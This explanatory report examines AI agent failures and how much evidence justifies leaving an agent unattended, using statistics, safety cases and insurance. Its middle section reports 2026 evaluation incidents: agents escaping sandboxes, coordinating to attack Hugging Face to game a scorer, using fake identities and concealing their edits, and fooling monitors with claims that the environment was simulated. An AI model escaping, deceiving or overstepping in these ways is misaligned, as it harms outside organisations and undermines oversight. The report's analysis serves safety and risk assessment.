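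*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The paper's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

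Whether the AWS engineer was in a moral crumple zone depends on details that Amazon has not published. If the engineer knew how much the role allowed and still switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, they had a good deal of control and deserve some blame. The term fits better if the engineer did not know about the extra permissions and was following normal practice. Amazon did not name the engineer or mention any punishment in its statement, so the consequences for that person may have been small.

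An agent that writes a confession can also draw blame away from people, although it cannot compensate anyone or fix the permissions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), Crane still blamed Railway's design more than the agent. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database for engineer Alexey Grigorev's course website, and Grigorev took the blame personally. According to Nolan, Grigorev wrote about having "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out changes from start to finish. The self-criticism seems fair because Grigorev controlled that choice, although AWS also had to help recover the data.

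Better records would make these disputes easier to settle. For the Replit case, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists the evidence an insurer would want, including the prompts, the database operations, the agent's messages and any human approvals. A company running the overnight job should also record who granted each permission.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Anyone deciding whether to use an agent would like to know how often it causes this kind of damage. Suppose agents do *N* jobs on live systems, a fraction *p* cause serious damage, and the public hears about a fraction *r* of those. The number of reported incidents is then about *Npr*, so

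*p* = reported incidents / (*N* × *r*).

Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many jobs agents have done or what share of their failures becomes public. To use invented numbers, ten reported incidents could mean one failure in 10,000 jobs, if agents did a million jobs and the public heard about a tenth of the failures. They could also mean one in 100,000, if agents did 100 million jobs and the public heard about one failure in a hundred. Nobody can tell from the incident reports alone which rate is closer to the truth.

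*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events, including 92 failures that involved no attacker. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, 24% involved actual harm. That percentage depends heavily on where the researchers found the cases, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The registry also includes only disclosed events, many of which were researchers' demonstrations of security flaws.

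Harm occurred in 54% of the registry's records involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving systems that ask for approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference as an effect of autonomy. The records for fully autonomous systems included many more real-world attacks and accidents, so the difference may reflect which events people disclosed. It could easily mislead someone choosing how much freedom to give an agent.

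Many smaller losses never reach the news. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists users' complaints from forums and code-sharing sites, including one that OpenAI's Codex app had deleted personal files on a Windows computer. Early reports can also remain uncorrected. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, still describes "significant data loss" without mentioning that Railway recovered the data.

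Comparing agents with engineers would require failure rates for both, and those are missing. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. GitLab described its engineer's mistake in unusual detail, but many companies would have kept such a mistake private. A deletion by an AI agent is also more newsworthy than one by an engineer, so a count of public reports could make agents look worse even if they failed less often.

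## Incidents in which agents left their test environments

The agents that deleted live databases were doing ordinary work, but other agents have acted against real organisations during tests of how well AI models can hack computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed such incidents in the summer of 2026. All three had turned off safeguards that normally block hacking, so that they could measure the most a model could do. They differed in how they restricted the agents' access to outside systems, and in what went wrong.

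### Broken isolation at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could install software through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Unlike the models in SandboxEscapeBench, these agents had no instructions to leave their sandboxes.

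The problem began in training on May 8, when an agent whose task depended on online documents it could not open tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes grew into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled security incidents still did not know about the message board in early July.

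In its technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on June 27 that staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, cancelled the agents' credentials and restarted the evaluations on July 7. By the end of the next day, agents had found new ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

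Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also got into one account on each of four other services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

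Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had by then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident a day later.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the flags by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn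 how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those flags look legitimate. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how the company responded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the agents' prompt. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how clearly the prompt set limits.

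### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs, all in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

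In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In a third test, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

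The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other cases as severe.

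In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When the company showed Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, the model was much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

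Anthropic also re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did at first, because the model kept attacking in most re-runs.

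### Permitted internet access at AISI

AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

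By these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). But most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, the percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would overstep again.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, but AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. The sandbox therefore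 protected a potential victim instead of containing the agent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents did not escape from AISI's sandbox or break an explicit rule. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. A human tester would hardly need to be told not to deceive a stranger with fake identities. Similarly, the babysitter in Baier's example had no explicit instructions against painting the nursery purple.

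Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the OpenAI incident, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before either company knew who was responsible.

### How long detection took

| Tester | First known unauthorised action | When the tester recognised the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
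| OpenAI | May 8 | July 19 | About ten weeks |
| Anthropic | January | July 24 for three incidents, August for the fourth | At least six months for the fourth |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | About three days |

AISI did best, but it had no live monitoring of the evaluation, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. A monitor that took three days to notice a problem would be too late to stop an agent merging customer records overnight.

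Earlier alerts help only if people act on them. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its staff let the run continue.

### Bad configuration, flawed training or disregard for limits

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* likewise treats them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because the same outside partner built all four environments. Misconfiguration explains less of what happened at AISI and OpenAI. AISI's agents had the internet access AISI intended. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct connections as designed, but agents could exploit the shared service, which had its own internet connection.

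Badly designed tasks probably played a part too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. At AISI, mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. But task design doesn't fully explain the incidents, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

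Training can also reward agents for overstepping. OpenAI found that during one training run of a research model, agents probed the systems around them increasingly often, and some earned rewards for answers they got by cheating. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions an earlier AISI finding that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated.

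Anthropic tested the effect of such training by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but the test used an unusually high share of flawed environments. Anthropic found problems in just over 10% of the environments it was using for real training in the spring. It could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

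Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly took part. Others refused. One agent objected to harming a real system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", as though that agent could give permission. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Some agents that seem to disregard limits may therefore be misjudging who sets them.

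These explanations are compatible, because harm outside a test depends on several things going wrong:

*P*(outside harm) = *P*(way out) × *P*(agent uses it | way out) × *P*(nobody stops it | agent uses it).

Configuration mainly affects the first term, training and task design mainly affect the second, and monitoring mainly affects the third. The OpenAI incident shows that the first term also depends on the agent, since a capable, persistent agent may find a way out nobody knew about.

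### What applies to commercial use

Companies that buy these models normally get safeguards that were removed for the tests. OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its commercial products can reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers for detecting cyberattacks would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them. Both companies ran these checks after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

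One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Auto mode avoids this weakness because its classifier never receives the agent's explanations.

Newer models behave better, but not reliably. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

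Safeguards against hacking would do little to make the overnight job safer, because deleting duplicate customer records is not a cyberattack and should not trigger a classifier that looks for attacks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was a commercial product. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. But some of the unintended actions on real websites that it disclosed in October 2026 happened during its own internal use, so an agent can overstep without the extreme conditions of the summer's incidents.

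The right precautions depend partly on the explanation. If configuration was the main problem, the company should test the boundary before the agent starts, for instance by trying to open the backup store from the agent's account. If flawed tasks and training were to blame, the risk is greatest when the agent cannot finish the job by permitted means, for example because the database blocks it from deleting a table. A rehearsal on a copy should reveal most of these obstacles, and the company can tell the agent to stop and leave a note if it meets another. If models knowingly disregard limits, written instructions will not be enough, so the database itself must block forbidden commands. Taking all these precautions is far less trouble than losing the database, so the company can take them without deciding which explanation is right.

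Safeguards on commercial models can also hinder the response to an incident. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers, and advised others to have one ready before an incident.

### New isolation and monitoring

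OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

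On June 27, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI's staff should now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

For its internal evaluations, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside evaluators to keep tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that each task has a solution. Before testing begins, evaluators should have the model try to escape under close supervision.

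Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access", and this advice would also suit ordinary deployments. The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the environment, but the statement about access is then false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

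### The regulatory response

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act since August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

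By December 6, the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests.

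A bill in the US Congress has a similar gap. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the Hugging Face incident. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain serious events that occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". All the incidents disclosed that summer happened during structured testing. Two of the organisations that Claude attacked had not noticed, and might never have found out if Anthropic had not chosen to search its records and tell them.

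## What record would justify leaving an agent unattended

A company that has limited what its agent can reach must still decide how long the agent has to work without a serious failure before it can be left unattended. Simple statistics gives a minimum, which depends heavily on how much damage a failure would do.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent takes *n* actions, each with the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, and no action affects any other. The probability that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record cannot show that *p* is zero, because a dangerous agent may have been lucky. But the higher *p* is, the less likely such luck becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the probability of a clean record to 5% and solve for *p*:

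(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes *n* actions without a failure, the rule of three puts its true failure rate at no more than 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

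Suppose the company gives its agent all the routine maintenance on the customer database, which takes 200 actions a day, or 73,000 a year. If a mistake could permanently destroy the data, the company might tolerate one disaster a century, or one in 7.3 million actions. By the rule of three, it would need to see 21.9 million actions without a disaster, which would take 300 years. If tested backups turned the same mistake into a brief outage, the company might tolerate one a year. It would then need to see only 219,000 actions without an outage, which would take three years. The backups don't make the agent more reliable, but they make its mistakes much less harmful, so the company needs only a hundredth of the evidence.

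More generally, if the agent takes *A* actions a year, a failure costs *L*, and the company can accept an average loss of *B* a year, the number of clean actions it needs is

*n* = 3*AL*/*B*.

The table applies this formula with invented costs and an acceptable loss of $10,000 a year.

| Worst outcome of a mistake | Cost | Tolerable frequency | Clean actions needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
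| Permanent loss of the database | $1,000,000 | Once a century | 21.9 million | 300 years |
| A long outage | $100,000 | Once a decade | 2.19 million | 30 years |
| A brief outage | $10,000 | Once a year | 219,000 | Three years |
| A few records to correct in the morning | About $190 | Once a week | About 4,200 | Three weeks |

In every row, the agent has to work without a failure for three times as long as the tolerable interval between failures. A year without a failure rules out only rates above three failures a year. No engineer could meet the standard in the first row either. Companies trust engineers with live databases for other reasons, and they keep backups.

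The third row assumes that the backups work. GitLab assumed the same until its engineer deleted the wrong files. But a company can test its backups much faster than its agent. If it restores the database successfully 300 times, the rule of three puts the failure rate of a restore below 1%. If the agent causes at most one outage a year and at most one restore in a hundred fails, the company should lose its data permanently no more than once a century. It would have reached the standard in the first row with 219,000 actions and 300 restores in place of 21.9 million actions. (With two estimates at 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold is about 90%.)

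The test can also reject a good agent. An agent that caused one outage every ten years would be ten times better than the company requires, but it would still have about a 26% chance of causing an outage during the three-year test. After one failure, the company would need a total of about 346,000 actions, or nearly five years of operation, to support the same claim.

### Limits of statistical testing

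Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Flight systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

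Copies of an AI agent are relatively cheap to run. If a developer ran 10,000 copies that each took 200 actions a day, it would collect 21.9 million actions in 11 days. It would be harder to make those actions relevant to the company's database. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. Eleven days of tests on artificial databases might include nothing like the company's old address columns or its two customers named Maria Lopez.

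Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now about the test itself, including whether the software that marks the answers is completely trustworthy. Tests of agents have the same weakness. If the company's checks detect only half of the agent's serious mistakes, the company needs twice as many apparently clean actions to support the same claim.

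Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and the program then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

After one year without a failure, the chance of another clean year is 50%, and the chance of a clean century is about 1%. After the three clean years in the table, the chance of a failure in the next year is still 25%. Someone with good reason to expect a reliable program can be more optimistic, but the optimism comes mainly from that reason. In one example, testers want a 50% chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand hours, so they have to believe almost the whole claim before they start.

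Fixing each mistake as it appears doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose testers repaired faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve reliability less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much worse that could make a program.

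Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers they respect consider it infeasible to estimate the probability of design faults, and believe that trying to do so tempts people to delude themselves. They reply that every method of approving a system leaves some doubt, and that a calculation can show when there is little reason for confidence. They also say they have not set a universal limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. The calculation is most useful to the company as a check on overconfidence. A manager who feels sure of an agent after a month without failures can learn from it that such a month is compatible with an average rate of three failures a month.

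### Why the calculation is optimistic

The rule of three assumes that actions are independent trials, but an agent that misunderstands a task may get every related action wrong. If the misunderstanding lasts only one night, the company could count nights instead of actions. It would still need three years of clean nights, or 1,095, to show fewer than one bad night a year. Failures that depend on a rare situation are a bigger problem. If the agent closes the accounts each December, three years of work contain only three trials of that job, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

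Dependence is also a problem when the company relies on a second safeguard. The estimate of one permanent loss a century holds only if the agent's mistakes and backup failures are unrelated. An agent that can delete the backups could cause both at once, as happened at PocketOS. Butler and Finelli show that independence is hard to establish by testing. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who therefore assumed independence would underestimate the whole system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

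Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately tend to fail on the same ones. A company that adds a second agent to check the first should expect that both will tend to fail on the same unusual records, even if different developers made them.

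The agent will also change. If the developer replaces the model every four months, no version will complete more than about 24,000 actions, and a clean record of that length is compatible with nine failures a year. Earlier versions provide some evidence about the next one, but less than it may seem. Under a simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in a row should put the chance of another at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good versions, the chance that the sixth falls short is therefore 1/7, or about 14%. The tasks may change too, and a record of correct merges is little evidence of how the agent would move the database to a new host.

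Attackers choose their inputs, so an agent's average performance on ordinary inputs may not show how it handles attacks. Someone who finds a hidden instruction that reliably makes the agent delete records can use it on an agent that has never made a mistake, and then on every other company's copy. The company can estimate this risk only by paying people to attack the agent, and it has to keep doing so because attackers learn new methods.

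Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a clean record from real work is better evidence than one from tests, as long as the agent cannot tell which nights' work people will examine closely. Butler and Finelli did not have to consider this possibility, because a program that controls an aircraft does not fly it better when engineers are watching.

All these problems except the last also affect an engineer's record to some degree, and even engineers may work more carefully when somebody is watching. The company can collect evidence that accumulates faster than serious failures do. For example, the agent's logs may show it reading a table it didn't need or trying a command that the database refused. If such events happen a hundred times as often as serious failures, a change in their frequency will be visible much sooner.

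### Safety cases

Since no realistic record is enough alone, engineers in several industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. A reader can then find the weakest step and ask whether the main claim would still hold if that step were wrong.

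AI developers have begun to write similar documents about their models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might pursue aims of its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were only estimating the level of risk. A safety case would imply that Anthropic had set an acceptable level in advance and shown that the model met it.

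The argument covers nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the data used to train later models. Three claims support the conclusion across all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

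Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report and some non-public evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It fully accepted the first of the three general claims and mostly accepted the other two. METR thought a model might learn in training not to write down its misaligned aims, so the absence of suspicious reasoning would prove little. It also thought a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.

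METR was also unimpressed by one of Anthropic's reassuring experiments, in which auditors found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those faults were broad and easy to trigger, and METR wanted to know whether auditors would find rare or subtle ones. Those are also the faults a company is least likely to see in a few months of its own logs.

METR's confidence therefore rested partly on the model's limited abilities, and that reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for about two days. A developer of such agents could hardly argue that they lose track of a task after tens of minutes, so it would need stronger evidence about how they behave.

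The outside review also changed the evidence. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, one of which was that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning, since that might have taught it to hide such reasoning. Anthropic first answered, in good faith, that such penalties had been negligible. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate further, find that they might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report.

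METR interviewed only one employee to confirm Anthropic's answers and could not directly verify some of the estimates it received. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication, though it changed nothing. Participating companies had no right to approve METR's later industry-wide assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR says this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability either.

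A company cannot use such a report as a safety case for its own database. The pilot report covers catastrophes and explicitly excludes ordinary errors such as hallucination, so an agent could delete one company's records by mistake without contradicting the report's conclusion. The company has to make its own argument about the job it gives the agent, and a short one might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
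|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the backups or payment data | Attempts to open them from the agent's account | A password left in a file or table the agent can read |
| The company can restore the database | 300 successful restores | A change to the database that the backup program does not support |
| The agent seldom makes a mistake that requires a restore | Rehearsals, and a record of similar work | A new model, or a job unlike the earlier ones |
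| Somebody would notice a bad merge within a day | Deliberate errors that the morning check caught | A reviewer who stops reading the log |
| The agent stops if it cannot finish by permitted means | Rehearsals in which the database refuses a command | An obstacle that nobody rehearsed |

Each claim in the table needs an owner who will withdraw it when its evidence goes out of date. METR criticised the pilot report for not making clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence without which Anthropic would have changed its conclusion. In the company's argument, the first two claims are critical. If either is false, a mistake could destroy the whole database, and the company would again need 21.9 million clean actions. A proof of isolation can supplement tests of the first claim, but only for the boundary it covers.

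### Certification and insurance

A certificate is useful to a company that cannot examine an agent itself. Relying on one is a form of the institution-based trust that people already place in doctors and pilots. What it shows depends on what the certifier checks. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter engineering practices for more dangerous uses. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the people who depend on the standard still could not agree on what following those practices showed about a system's reliability. They also complained that nobody was systematically collecting evidence of how well the practices worked.

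According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also has an advisory annex that sets out how many hours of failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each level of safety. The strictest level for systems in continuous use permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, software would need 300 million failure-free hours to qualify, or about 34,000 years for a single copy. Widely used software can accumulate that many hours across its users, but only hours on the same version in similar conditions should count.

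A certificate for an AI agent would have to name the model version, the software around it, the permissions and the type of work. A certificate for the model alone would mean little, because Qu and colleagues found that the same model overstepped far more often in one product than in another. Updates are frequent, so companies will often run uncertified agents if every update cancels the certificate, but if none does, the certificate will soon describe a different agent. A certifier could instead repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and cancel the certificate only if the results get worse.

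Insurers can pay for an agent's failures, and they can also pool evidence about how often failures happen. A company with one year free of outages can rule out only a rate of more than three a year. If each outage costs $10,000, a cautious insurer might allow for $30,000 in yearly claims, which is probably more than the agent saves. But an insurer with 100 similar customers and no claims in a year can rule out a rate of more than three outages a year among all of them, or $300 in yearly claims per customer. It could then offer a lower price than any one customer's record would justify. These numbers assume that the customers' risks are unrelated, which is doubtful if they all use the same model.

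Insurers also see losses that companies would prefer not to publish, so their claims records could eventually supply the failure rates that incident reports lack. For example, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, cites two studies with the reinsurance company Swiss Re that compared insurance claims against its cars with claims against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% lower and there were no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims were 92% lower. Waymo took part in this research, but insurers have a financial reason to judge risk accurately.

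### Waymo's record

Waymo has published one of the longest records for a machine doing dangerous work without a person at the controls. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The company compares its crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

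| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The difference in serious crashes is too large to be luck. If the conditions were the same and Waymo's true average were nine serious crashes over this distance, still far below 58, it would have had only about a 2% chance of three or fewer. Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to show this, but proving a near-zero crash rate would take far more, because human drivers crash often enough to provide a clear comparison. A company could judge its agent the same way if it knew how often engineers cause serious damage, but nobody has published such a figure.

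The human benchmark comes from police records and local traffic data. Because human drivers don't report many of their crashes, Waymo assumes that about 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and adjusts the benchmark upwards. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, and its cities have little snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it is more useful for comparing Waymo with existing traffic than with a sober professional in a new car. Waymo agrees that the second comparison would be valuable but says the data on miles driven does not exist.

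Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warning that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for reliable statistics. It also says that it uses a separate safety case, not the crash record, to decide before each release whether a new version is safe enough, and that it uses the record afterwards to check whether the process worked.

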